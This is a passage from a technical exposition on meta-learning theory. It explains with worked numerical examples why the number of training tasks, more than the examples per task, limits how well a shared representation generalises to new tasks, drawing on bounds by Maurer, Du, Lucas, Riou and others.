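Statisticians know this problem from cluster sampling, in which a survey team picks villages at random and then interviews several households in each. Neighbours resemble one another, so the twentieth household in a village adds less information than the first household in a new one. According to a survey manual from Nutrition International, surveying 1,200 households in 60 clusters of 20 gives higher precision than surveying them in 40 clusters of 30, but it costs more because the team has to travel to more places.

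The usual measure of resemblance is the intraclass correlation, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)$, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Grouping the data multiplies the variance by $1 + (n-1)\rho$, compared with drawing the same number of examples each from a separate cluster. In the table $\rho$ is 0.2, so with $n = 100$ the factor is 20.8, and the 2,500 examples are equivalent to about 120 independent ones. With $n = 10{,}000$, the 250,000 examples are equivalent to about 125. The effective number of examples can never exceed $T/\rho$, which is 125 here.

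The same ceiling applies to cluster randomised trials in medicine, which assign whole hospitals or medical practices to a treatment instead of individual patients. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, calculated the power of such trials, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. With 15 clusters in each arm and a treatment effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, a trial needs 25 patients per cluster for 80% power if the intracluster correlation $\rho$ is 0.02, and 98 if it is 0.05. If $\rho$ is 0.10, no number of patients per cluster is enough, and the trial has to recruit more clusters. Adding clusters can bring power as close to 100% as needed.

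Trial designers often can't add clusters. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* describes two trials that could use only the general practices that agreed to take part. Someone training a representation may similarly have plenty of data from each of a few sources but no easy way to find another.

The same formula applies to testing language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population. Questions correspond to tasks, and a model's repeated answers to one question correspond to examples. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Compared with asking each question once, asking it four times halves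 the variance of the overall score, but asking it a million times reduces the variance by only two thirds.

DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and questions on the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error of a DROP score roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Comparing two representations on the same tasks removes some of the luck. If a task is hard for both, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their losses. By Miller's formula, if two models have evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference. But one representation can be better on some tasks and worse on others, and that variation doesn't cancel. For choosing a representation, $\sigma_b$ should therefore measure how much the difference in loss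 varies between tasks. If one representation is better by the same margin on every task, $\sigma_b$ is zero and the number of tasks hardly matters.

### When every task is a single point

Maurer and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why $\sqrt{n}$ is missing from their bound for new tasks. Suppose that every task in the environment consists of one input with one correct output. Every example drawn from a task is then the same pair, so increasing the number of examples per task, $n$, adds no information, and $T$ tasks amount to $T$ examples of a single ordinary learning problem.

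The brief thought experiment shows that in some environments $n$, the number of examples per training task, makes no difference, but it gives no lower bound or rate. Later authors credit it with more than this. Du and colleagues cite it as an example in which an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, or $1/T$ in the realizable case, is unavoidable even as $n$ goes to infinity. They explain that an average over $T$ random tasks approaches its true value at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$.

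Deriving that claim from the remark takes two more steps. One is to apply a known lower bound for learning a single problem from $T$ examples. For yes-or-no problems, such bounds are of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the agnostic case and $1/T$ in the realizable case, the same two rates Du and colleagues give.

The other step is to restrict the heads. If a head may output any constant, it can fit its task's only point perfectly with any representation, even one that discards the input. Every representation then has zero loss, so the learner cannot choose a bad one. The argument works if, for example, $\mathcal{F}$ contains just one head, because the learner then has only $h$ to choose and exactly $T$ examples to choose it with. With both steps, Du and colleagues are right about the worst case.

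Some current research uses tasks very similar to single-point tasks. In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) train neural networks to act as statistical estimators. For each task, they pick a parameter at random, simulate a dataset of $n$ observations from it, and train the network to recover the parameter. The network receives the whole dataset as one input, with the parameter as its target, so each task supplies a single training pair, however many observations it has.

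More observations make each of these pairs more informative, but the network also has to be more accurate to match a good estimator, which improves as its dataset grows. In Li and Yang's guarantees, the number of training tasks has to grow with $n$, polynomially in general and almost in proportion to $n$ under stronger smoothness conditions. They can meet this requirement because a computer generates their tasks, but anyone who has to collect tasks from hospitals or users can't easily get more.

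### Two representations and ordinary tasks

The same limit appears outside the single-point environment, in ordinary tasks that contain many different examples.

Suppose every input is a picture of an object that is round or square and red or green, with all four combinations equally common. The correct answer depends on the shape in 55% of tasks and on the colour in the other 45%. Which shape or colour counts as "yes" varies from task to task, so each task needs its own head. The representation can hold only one yes-or-no feature, so it must keep either the shape or the colour.

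A head that receives the wrong feature can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. Keeping the shape gives an average error of $0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.225$ on new tasks, which is 0.05 lower than the $0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.275$ from keeping the colour.

Now give the learner unlimited data from each training task, so that it knows for certain which tasks depend on shape and which on colour. The joint training objective keeps whichever feature suits more of the training tasks. With $T = 25$, the colour tasks are in the majority in about 31% of draws, and the learner then keeps the wrong feature. With $T = 101$ this happens in about 16% of draws, and with $T = 401$ in about 2%. (Odd numbers rule out ties.)

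The standard error explains these figures. On each task, the two representations' losses differ by either +0.5 or −0.5, so the standard deviation of the difference across tasks is almost exactly 0.5. The standard error of the average difference is therefore about 0.1 at $T = 25$, twice the 0.05 gap that the learner needs to detect, and about 0.025 at $T = 401$, half the gap.

With 100 examples per task, the learner would almost always make the same choice as with unlimited data. The wrong feature fits about 54% of the training answers, even with the better of its two possible heads, while the right one fits all of them. Going from 100 examples per task to a billion would therefore barely change the 31%.

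When colour tasks are in the majority, keeping the colour gives the lowest possible average error across the training tasks. The learner therefore has zero excess risk on those tasks but an excess risk of 0.05 on new tasks, and it cannot detect the problem from its training data.

A different rule for choosing the feature wouldn't help in general. A learner that always kept the shape would be right here, but always wrong in the mirror-image environment, where the shares are 45% and 55%. If the learner might face either environment and has no reason to expect one over the other, siding with the majority of the training tasks gives the lowest average chance of a mistake, which is 31% at $T = 25$. Any other rule must therefore be wrong at least 31% of the time in at least one of the two environments.

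This gives a lower bound for every $T$. Let the two shares differ by $1/\sqrt{T}$, so that the environment gets harder to read as the number of tasks grows. The gap in error is then $0.5/\sqrt{T}$, which is also about one standard error, so the majority misleads in about 16% of draws when $T$ is large. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its cost gives an expected excess risk of at least about

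$$0.16 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{T}} = \frac{0.08}{\sqrt{T}}$$

in at least one of the two environments, for every value of $n$. So in the agnostic case the $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the upper bound of Maurer and colleagues is real, and tighter mathematics can't turn it into $1/\sqrt{nT}$ for all environments. The example has only two representations, however, so it doesn't settle how many tasks a large class of representations needs, which is the question that defeated Baxter.

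The example also depends on the representation having room for only one feature. With room for two, it would keep both shape and colour, and it would fail only if all 25 training tasks happened to be of one kind, which has a probability of about three in ten million. A learner with enough room can escape the $1/\sqrt{T}$ limit if the training tasks together require every feature. A representation with hundreds of features can still run into the limit if the environment requires more features than it can hold, because the last few places then go to whichever features happened to help most on the training tasks.

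### Kinds of task that never come up

Having enough room is no help with a feature that the training data never called for. If a kind of task has probability $p$, then $T$ independent draws miss it completely with probability

$$(1-p)^T.$$

The number of examples per task doesn't appear in this formula, since a kind of task that was never drawn supplies no examples. For a kind that makes up 1% of the environment, the chance of missing it is 37% with 100 training tasks and 5% with 300. Getting the chance below 1% takes 459 tasks.

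The effect is noticeable even in small environments. Suppose each task is to recognise one of the 26 letters, all equally likely, and the learner draws 26 tasks with replacement. It has a 36% chance of missing any particular letter, so on average it misses about nine. This may not matter, because the features that identify O, C and G probably also work for Q. A missing kind of task does harm only if it needs a feature that the other kinds don't.

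One rare kind of task has a limited effect on the average error on new tasks. If the learner has an error of 0.5 on any kind it missed in training, the expected contribution of a kind with probability $p$ is $0.5\,p(1-p)^T$. This is largest when $p$ is about $1/T$, where it is about $0.18/T$. A representation with room for every feature could avoid this error, so this is the realizable case, and the result is of the same order as the $1/T$ that Du and colleagues give for it.

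Many rare kinds of task together can increase the average error much more. If an environment has 100 equally common kinds, each with its own feature, then after 100 training tasks 37% of new tasks belong to a kind the learner has never seen, which adds 0.18 to the average error. After 300 training tasks, they add about 0.025.

A low average error can hide failures on rare tasks, so some methods evaluate a representation by its error on the worst training task instead. These methods still cannot detect failures on kinds of task that are missing from the training set.

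*Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) analyses a method of this type, which selects the representation that minimises the complexity of the head needed for the most demanding training task. The paper proves that more examples per training task make the error on a new task fall faster as the new task's own sample grows. This need not contradict the idea that only the number of tasks counts, because the theorem assumes that every kind of task is reasonably likely to come up. It also requires the number of training tasks to grow with $n$, at least as fast as $(\ln n)^{1+\nu\gamma}$, where $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants.

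The formula for missed kinds shows where such a requirement could come from. Two tasks count as the same kind if their errors fall at nearly the same rate under a given representation. As $n$ grows, the guarantee gets sharper and the rates must match more closely, so each kind covers a narrower range of tasks and is less likely to be drawn. The probability $p$ of drawing a given kind can shrink like $(\ln n)^{-\nu\gamma}$. The chance of missing that kind is at most $e^{-pT}$. With $T$ of order $(\ln n)^{1+\nu\gamma}$, $pT$ is of order $\ln n$, so the chance of a miss falls like a power of $1/n$. The number of tasks can grow slowly, since $\ln n$ only doubles when $n$ goes from 100 to 10,000, but a fixed number is not enough.

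### A lower bound for partly observed environments

Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*, prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm and doesn't contain $n$. Their learner has to estimate the parameters of a new task, such as the weights of a regression, after training on $T$ other tasks. The bound rests on these assumptions:

- The environment contains $J$ tasks whose true parameters are all at least $2\delta$ apart, so confusing two of them is a real mistake.
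- The tasks are hard to tell apart from data. One example provides at most $\alpha$ bits of evidence for one task over another, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.
- The training tasks and the new task are all different, and together they don't exhaust the environment, so $T + 1 < J$.

Let $\psi(\delta)$ be the loss when an estimate is off by $\delta$, which is $\delta^2$ for squared error. With $m$ examples of the new task, the worst-case risk of any method is at least

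$$\psi(\delta)\,\frac{\log_2(J-T) - m\alpha - 1}{\log_2 J}.$$

The proof treats estimating the new task as guessing which of $J$ tasks it is, since an estimate that is off by less than $\delta$ is closer to the true task than to any other. With unlimited training data, the learner at best knows exactly which $T$ tasks it trained on. That rules out $T$ candidates for the new task and leaves $J - T$, so the learner still lacks $\log_2(J-T)$ bits of information. The new task's own examples provide at most $m\alpha$ bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the shortfall into a minimum probability of guessing wrong.

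In an environment of 1,024 tasks, with five examples of the new task and $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound is $0.65\,\psi(\delta)$ without any training tasks. Training on 512 tasks lowers it to $0.55\,\psi(\delta)$, because ruling out half the candidates saves the learner only one bit out of ten. After 960 tasks, the bound is $0.25\,\psi(\delta)$.

In this setting the new task is never one of the training tasks, whereas an environment in Baxter's sense can produce the same task twice. A weaker version of the result still holds for such an environment. If all $J$ tasks are equally likely on every draw, the new task is not among the training tasks with probability at least $1 - T/J$, so the average risk is at least $1 - T/J$ times the original bound. With 512 training tasks, this is about $0.27\,\psi(\delta)$.

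A bigger reservation is that the bound would hold even for a learner that knew all $J$ tasks in advance, because it still wouldn't know which of them the new task was. The learner could work that out from more examples of the new task. With 16 examples instead of five, the bound after 512 training tasks drops to zero. Lucas and colleagues have therefore proved that no amount of data per training task can make up for too few examples of an unfamiliar new task, but not that the learner ends up with a poor representation. The example with shape and colour does show that the representation can be poor, since its heads are ideal and the only possible mistake is keeping the wrong feature.

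Lucas and colleagues call their assumption about how tasks are related relatively weak, and say their bounds may be too pessimistic as a result. Unlike their lower bound for partly observed environments, their lower bound for linear regression depends on the training data only through the total $nT$, so more examples per task lower it just as more tasks do. They suspect that the standard proof techniques lose precision when there are many tasks.

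They also derive an upper bound for regression tasks whose weights vary randomly around a common average. As $n$ goes to infinity with $T$ and $m$ held constant, this bound levels off at a value of order

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{m + 2r\,\dfrac{T}{T+\kappa^2}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance on the new task, $r$ is the ratio of that noise variance to the variance of the weights between tasks, and $\kappa \ge 1$ measures how unevenly the inputs spread over their dimensions. In this formula, all the training data together count for at most $2r$ extra examples of the new task. If the noise variance is ten times the variance between tasks, that is 20 examples, and further training tasks only bring the total closer to 20. The average of the weights is all that these tasks share, and knowing it perfectly doesn't reveal how far the new task departs from it. In simulations with polynomial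 regression, adding tasks helped a great deal at first. The error then levelled off above zero, and further examples of the new task became more useful than further training tasks.

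## How fast the error falls as tasks are added

How much each added training task lowers the task-sampling error depends on how informative that task is. If different tasks favour different representations, the error in the worst environment falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$. If one representation suits every task, it falls like $1/T$. Both rates come from short calculations that assume unlimited data from each training task, so they don't depend on $n$.

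### Near-ties and the 1/√T rate

The learner in the earlier example has room for either shape or colour, but not both. If shape tasks make up $(1+g)/2$ of the environment and colour tasks the rest, so that their shares differ by $g$, then keeping colour instead of shape raises the error on new tasks by $g/2$.

In a draw of $T$ tasks, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. The chance that the majority misleads the learner is therefore about $\Phi(-g\sqrt{T})$, where $\Phi(-x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls more than $x$ standard deviations below its mean. The expected excess risk is the cost of the mistake times its probability:

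$$\frac{g}{2}\,\Phi(-g\sqrt{T}).$$

For 400 training tasks, this gives:

| Difference in shares, $g$ | Cost of the wrong feature | Chance of keeping it | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 42% | 0.0021 |
| 0.0375 | 0.019 | 23% | 0.0042 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.3% | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.000003 |

The worst case is a difference of about $0.75/\sqrt{T}$, which is just small enough for the learner to miss often. The expected excess risk is then about $0.085/\sqrt{T}$, slightly above the earlier lower bound of $0.08/\sqrt{T}$. The mirror-image argument also applies to it.

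The square root comes from how slowly evidence builds up. Suppose the learner must work out which kind of task is more common. Each shape task multiplies the odds in favour of shape by $(1+g)/(1-g)$, and each colour task divides them by the same factor, so most of the evidence cancels. The expected surplus of shape tasks is only $gT$, and each surplus task adds about $2g$ to the logarithm of the odds, for a total of about $2g^2T$. Detecting a difference half as large with the same confidence therefore takes four times as many tasks.

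This rate describes the worst environment for each $T$, and that environment changes as $T$ grows. In a fixed environment with two candidate representations, the error eventually falls much faster. With shares of 55% and 45%, the expected excess risk is about 0.001 after 400 tasks and less than 0.000002 after 1,600. Such a sudden drop is less likely with a rich class of representations, because some candidates are likely to be almost as good as the best one.

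### When a single failure is enough

In the realizable case, some representation works perfectly on every task, so the learner can discard any candidate that fails even once. A representation that fails on a fraction $p$ of the environment survives $T$ training tasks with probability $(1-p)^T$, which is at most $e^{-pT}$. If the learner has $N$ candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every survivor fails on at most a fraction

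$$\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{T}$$

of tasks. With losses between 0 and 1, the excess risk (with ideal heads) can't be larger than that. For a million candidates, 10,000 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, it is at most 0.0017. In the agnostic case, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.03 for each candidate. The chosen representation may look better than it is by that much while the best one looks worse, so the guarantee is 0.06.

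Variance explains the difference. A loss between 0 and 1 with a small average $r$ has a variance of at most $r$, so its average over $T$ tasks has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{r/T}$. For the representation to have zero loss on the training tasks, its average loss there must fall $r$ below its true average. That is plausible only when $r$ is no larger than about $\sqrt{r/T}$, which means $r$ is at most about $1/T$. In the shape and colour example, the two features' losses differ by 0.5 on every task, however small their average difference is, so the variance of the difference doesn't shrink with its average.

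An environment doesn't have to be perfectly realizable to benefit. If the best representation has a small error $r^*$, standard refinements of this argument give an excess risk of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{r^*\ln(N/\delta)}{T}} + \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{T}.$$

With $r^* = 0.01$ and the other numbers as before, this is about 0.006, up to a constant factor. The $1/\sqrt{T}$ term is the larger one only when $T$ exceeds $\ln(N/\delta)/r^*$, or about 1,700 tasks here.

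The $1/T$ rate also requires each training task to have enough data to reveal a failure. Aliakbarpour and colleagues analyse representations that give each input a single score, with heads that answer "yes" when the score is above some cutoff. They prove that two examples per task are enough to learn the representation in the realizable case. But their guarantee requires on the order of $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ tasks to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so the guaranteed error falls only like $\sqrt{d/T}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

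To see why, suppose a bad score places a tenth of the examples, all positive, just below another tenth, all negative, and ranks everything else correctly. The best cutoff has an error of 0.1. Two randomly drawn examples reveal this misranking only if one comes from each group, which has a probability of $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. If the groups are half as large, the error halves, but the probability of drawing such a pair falls to a quarter.

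### What a richer class of representations costs

Both guarantees depend on $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. In both cases, the number of tasks needed to reach a fixed error is proportional to $\ln N$. For a fixed number of tasks, doubling $\ln N$ doubles the guaranteed error in the realizable case and multiplies it by about 1.4 in the agnostic case.

This cost is real for some classes. Suppose the objects fall into $v$ categories, such as toys, tools and cups, and each task concerns one category. The representation can keep shape for some categories and colour for others, so there are $2^v$ candidates, and $\ln N$ is proportional to $v$. If the categories are equally common, each supplies only about $T/v$ training tasks. With a near-tie between shape and colour in every category, the expected excess risk is about

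$$\frac{0.085}{\sqrt{T/v}} = 0.085\sqrt{\frac{v}{T}}.$$

In a realizable version, all tasks in a category need the same feature, so one training task settles the choice. The worst case now involves rare categories. Suppose each of the $v$ categories has probability $1/T$, and the remaining tasks come from a category whose feature the learner already knows. With a probability of about 37%, no training task comes from a given rare category, and the learner has to guess its feature, which gives an expected error of 0.25 on that category. The expected excess risk is therefore about $0.09\,v/T$.

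With 100 categories, the two lower bounds are:

| Training tasks | Agnostic: tasks in a category disagree | Realizable: tasks in a category agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| 2,000 | 0.019 | 0.0046 |
| 4,000 | 0.013 | 0.0023 |

Halving the task-sampling error takes four times as many tasks in the agnostic case, where the rate is $1/\sqrt{T}$, and twice as many in the realizable case. Cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many tasks in the agnostic case and ten times as many in the realizable case. The total error falls more slowly when part of it comes from the head. If the head and task sampling each contribute an error of 0.02, quadrupling the number of tasks in the agnostic case halves only the task-sampling part, so the total falls from 0.04 to 0.03.

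Baxter left open how many tasks a neural network with $W$ weights needs. The construction doesn't answer this question, because the network's weights may not allow $W$ independent choices of this kind.

When tasks have no low-dimensional representation in common, adding them can help far less. In linear regression with weights anywhere in a ball, the lower bound by Lucas and colleagues is of order

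$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^2\,(2^{-d}\,nT + m)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\gamma$ measures the scale of the inputs. In 20 dimensions, a million training examples lower this bound by no more than one extra example of the new task. Lucas and colleagues attribute the factor $2^{-d}$ to the amount of data it takes to cover a space that grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Why covering-number proofs add logarithms

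A covering-number proof replaces a network's infinitely many weight settings with a finite grid, which introduces a rounding error. The grid has to become finer as $T$ grows so that this error doesn't dominate a bound of order $1/T$.

The proof by Li and Yang shows where the logarithm enters. Their grid has a spacing proportional to $1/T$. If the vector of $W$ weights has length at most $\Gamma$ and the loss changes by at most $L$ times the change in the weights, the grid needs no more than about $(1+2\Gamma LT)^W$ points. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $T$ gives

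$$\frac{W\ln(1+2\Gamma LT)}{T}.$$

With $\Gamma L = 1$, the logarithm is 9.9 for 10,000 tasks and 14.5 for a million. Increasing the number of tasks by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the bound by a factor of 68 instead of 100.

In the agnostic case, an argument that starts with a coarse grid and adds finer grids for the remaining differences can often remove this factor. The finer grids have many more points, but neighbouring points have almost the same loss, so their losses can differ only slightly by chance. Bounds that use Gaussian averages, such as those by Maurer and colleagues, can benefit from this.

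### Fast rates for noisy tasks

Realizability is only one way to get a $1/T$ rate. Li and Yang's tasks are noisy: a finite dataset doesn't determine the parameter that generated it, so even the ideal estimator makes errors. The part of their excess risk bound that comes from having a limited number of tasks is nevertheless of order

$$\frac{W\big((\ln n)^2 + \ln T\big)}{T}.$$

The squared loss makes this possible. For a single parameter $\theta$, let $F$ be the network's estimate and $F^*$ the ideal estimate, which is the average of $\theta$ given the dataset. The difference between their losses is

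$$(F-\theta)^2 - (F^*-\theta)^2 = (F-F^*)(F+F^*-2\theta).$$

If all estimates and parameters lie within a range of length $D$, the size of this difference is at most $2D\,|F-F^*|$. The mean of $(F-F^*)^2$ is exactly the network's excess risk, so the mean square of the difference is at most $4D^2$ times the excess risk. A network that is nearly as good as the ideal rule must therefore make nearly the same estimates. Two very different networks can't both be close to the ideal, which rules out the near-ties that cause the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate.

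The number of tasks needed depends heavily on whether the rate is $1/T$ or $1/\sqrt{T}$. To match the large-sample efficiency of classical estimators, the network's excess risk has to fall faster than $1/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$ observations per dataset, and ignoring constants, logarithms and network size, this requires more than about 1,000 tasks at the $1/T$ rate and more than a million at the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate.

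The guarantee, however, compares the trained network with the ideal rule rather than with the best network in its class, and it includes three times the best network's excess risk. If the best network falls short of the ideal by 0.01, the guarantee levels off at 0.03. It therefore doesn't rule out slower convergence to the best network when the class lacks the ideal rule.

### Learning a prior

*Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) proves a $1/T$ rate that doesn't need squared loss or realizable tasks. The learner transfers a prior $\pi$, which is a probability distribution over predictors, instead of a single representation. On each task, it computes the Gibbs posterior, the distribution that minimises the average training loss on the $n$ examples plus a penalty for moving away from $\pi$.

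For a single task with $n$ examples, the excess risk is generally of order $\sqrt{D_\pi/n}$, up to logarithms, where $D_\pi$ measures how poorly the prior suits the task. It improves to $D_\pi/n$ under Bernstein's condition, which requires the mean squared difference in loss between any predictor and the best one to be at most a constant times the mean difference. Riou and colleagues prove that a version of this condition always holds between priors, even if it fails within every task. Learning the prior from $T$ tasks therefore adds only a term of order $1/T$ to the excess risk.

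The proof looks at the score that task $t$ gives to a prior, which is the lowest value of the penalised training loss:

$$s_t(\pi) = -\frac{1}{\alpha n}\,\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\Big[e^{-\alpha n \hat R_t(\theta)}\Big].$$

Here $\hat R_t(\theta)$ is the average training loss of predictor $\theta$, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty. Lower scores are better. The logarithm is curved, so an equal mixture of two priors scores better than the average of their separate scores. The advantage is at least proportional to the squared difference between those scores. A prior with almost the same average score as the best prior therefore can't have very different scores from it on individual tasks, because a mixture of the two would then beat the best prior.

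This step works only if the learner may choose the mixture. Suppose it can choose only between a prior over predictors that use shape and one over predictors that use colour. Their scores differ by about 0.5 on every task, so the mean squared difference is 0.25, while the average difference is $g/2$ and can be as small as we like. No constant makes Bernstein's condition hold for all such environments. A half-and-half mixture avoids the problem, because the new task's examples can show which feature it needs. The mixture adds only about $\ln 2/(\alpha n)$ to the penalty. The $1/\sqrt{T}$ lower bound applies to a learner that has to discard one of the features before it sees the new task.

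The final guarantee still holds when the candidates exclude mixtures, but it uses a looser comparison. It measures risk relative to the best predictor for each task and multiplies the best prior's excess risk by two, or by four under Bernstein's condition within tasks. In the environment with shares of 55% and 45%, every task has a perfect predictor, so the error of 0.225 from keeping shape is all excess risk. Twice that is 0.45, which is above the 0.275 from keeping colour. The guarantee therefore holds whichever feature the learner keeps, and it doesn't contradict the lower bound.

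A learned prior helps most when tasks are similar and numerous. Suppose there are $T$ training tasks with $n$ examples each, and a million possible predictors, but only ten of them are ever the best one for a task. Leaving out constants, the error bound for learning each task alone is $\ln(10^6)/n$, or $13.8/n$. With a learned prior, the bound by Riou and colleagues is about $2.3/n + 132/T$, which is lower once $T$ exceeds about $11.5\,n$. If every predictor is the best one for some task, there is nothing useful to learn from the other tasks, and the second term grows to order $10^6/T$.

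The theorem applies to exact Gibbs posteriors, which are often too hard to compute, so practitioners use simpler approximations. Riou and colleagues leave open when the $1/T$ result also holds for these approximations.

### Refitting the representation for each new task

A learner can also avoid committing to a representation by keeping its training data. For linear features with half-space heads, Aliakbarpour and colleagues compare a learner that must output one representation with one that may output any procedure for handling new tasks. Both get on the order of $K\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples per task. The guarantee for a fixed representation requires about $dK^2/\varepsilon^4$ tasks, up to logarithms, while the unrestricted learner needs only about $d$ tasks, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

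The second result comes from reducing the problem to multitask learning. In the simplest case, the new task has as many examples as each training task. The learner adds the new task's examples to the stored data and runs multitask learning on all $T+1$ tasks. The tasks are independent draws from the same environment, so the new task has the same expected error as any of the others. The guarantee for the average training task therefore also covers the new task, and this guarantee does improve with $n$.

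With $d = 10{,}000$, $K = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two requirements are about 250 billion tasks and 10,000 tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each task would need about 11,500 examples. Both requirements are upper bounds, so the true gap may be much smaller. The unrestricted learner must also store all its data and retrain for every new task, so it loses much of the convenience of a reusable representation.

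### Measuring what the representation reveals about its data

The bounds so far depend on how many representations the learner could have chosen. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, Jose and Simeone (2021) instead measure how much the learner's choice depends on the training data. They use mutual information, written $I$, which is zero if the learner's output is independent of the data and grows as the output reveals more about the data. Their result applies to any shared setting that a learner can transfer, including a representation.

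They bound the average gap between the loss on new tasks and the loss on the training data. If each task uses the same $n$ examples to fit its head and to measure its loss, the gap is at most

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(h;\,\text{all training data})}{T}}}_{\text{environment}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\eta}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_\mu^2\, I(f;\,S\mid\mu)}{n}}}_{\text{within a task}},$$

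where $S$ is the task's training sample, and $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_\mu^2$ limit how widely the losses vary. For losses between 0 and 1, both are at most 1/4. If the learner picks from $N$ representations, the information in its choice can't exceed $\ln N$, so the environment part is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$. This has the same form as the earlier agnostic bound. It can be much smaller if the learner tends to choose the same representation whichever tasks it sees.

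A small gap doesn't imply a good representation, though. A learner that always outputs the same useless representation has an environment part of zero. Unlike bounds on excess risk, these bounds only show whether the training loss reliably estimates the loss on new tasks.

Mutual information can also be infinite, for example when a learner computes continuous weights directly from continuous data. Rezazadeh, Jose and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Conditional Mutual Information-Based Generalization Bound for Meta Learning* by imagining a pool of $2T$ tasks with $2n$ examples each. Coin flips decide which half of the tasks, and which half of each task's examples, the learner receives. Their bound depends on how much information the learner's output gives about the flips. This information is always finite because there are only $1+n$ flips per training task.

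With a loss range of 1 and $n = 100$, the worst-case bound is about 13, which is still too large to be useful. More examples per task raise this bound, because each example adds a flip that the representation could reveal. So $n$ can affect the environment part even though the formula divides only by $T$. The environment part is below 0.1 only if the representation reveals at most 0.005 units of information per task, out of a possible 70.

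### Separate support and query sets

Many methods divide each training task's examples into a support set, which they use to fit the task's predictor, and a query set, which they use to test it. One example is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which learns initial weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. For this kind of training, Jose and Simeone's bound contains only the environment part:

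$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(h;\,\text{all training data})}{T}}.$$

The within-task part disappears because the predictor is fitted without the query examples. Overfitting to the support set raises the query loss, whereas it would lower an ordinary training loss. The query loss of a representation fixed in advance is therefore an unbiased estimate of its loss on a new task with a support set of the same size. Only the choice of representation can make the average query loss misleadingly low.

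The number of examples can still matter even if the bound doesn't include $n$. With five support examples per task, the query loss and the loss on new tasks may both be high even though the gap between them is small. More support examples can lower both losses without changing the bound on the gap. More query examples make each task's loss less noisy, which can reduce $\sigma^2$, but they can't remove the variation between tasks.

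In *Improving Few-Shot Learning through Multi-task Representation Learning Theory*, Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2020) discuss a related bound of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ for support-query training that also doesn't depend on the number of examples per task. They accept that it might explain why such training works with very few examples when there are extremely many tasks. But they find it of little practical use, because it doesn't show what else to change when no more tasks are available.

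## When samples per task do help: tasks that cover every shared feature

The lower bound of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ is for the worst-case environment. The linear guarantees by Du and colleagues and by Tripuraneni and colleagues improve with the total number of training examples, $nT$. They avoid the lower bound by imposing conditions on how the training tasks relate to one another and to the new task. Each of the three main conditions rules out one of the examples in which extra data per task made no difference.

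### What the tasks must have in common

One condition is that each task's labels, including the new task's, are a linear function of the same true representation, apart from random noise. The shape and colour example doesn't meet this condition because no single feature fits every task.

The inputs of different tasks must also be related. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks share one input distribution, with equal variance in every direction. Du and colleagues require only that, along every direction, the training inputs have at least $c$ times the variance of the new task's inputs, for some $c > 0$. This has to hold for only a constant fraction of the training tasks. The part of the error that comes from the representation is proportional to $1/c$, so if the new inputs have four times the variance of the training inputs along some direction, that part can be four times as large.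 The condition fails in the thought experiment by Maurer and colleagues, where each task consists of one repeated data point, because inputs that never vary cannot cover the directions a new task needs.

For nonlinear representations, Du and colleagues require all tasks to have the same input distribution. In their example, the tasks share a collection of photographs, and each task is to decide whether a photograph belongs to a particular class. Baxter's character tasks wouldn't meet this requirement, because half the images in each task show that task's own character.

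The last condition is task diversity, meaning that the training tasks between them use every feature. With linear heads, we can measure it by

$$\nu = \min_{\|u\|=1}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w_t\cdot u)^2,$$

where $w_t$ is the true head of task $t$ and $u$ is a direction in the $K$-dimensional feature space. This is the mean squared weight that the training tasks put on the direction they use least. If the heads have length 1, their mean squared weights along $K$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, so $\nu$ can't exceed $1/K$. Du and colleagues require it to be at least a constant fraction of $1/K$. If some direction matters only to kinds of task that never came up in training, $\nu$ is zero and the condition fails.

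Their main theorem also has some smaller conditions. It requires at least $2K$ training tasks, $n$ well above $d$, and $m$ well above $K$, and it averages over new tasks whose heads do not favour any direction much more than the others.

### How all the examples come to count

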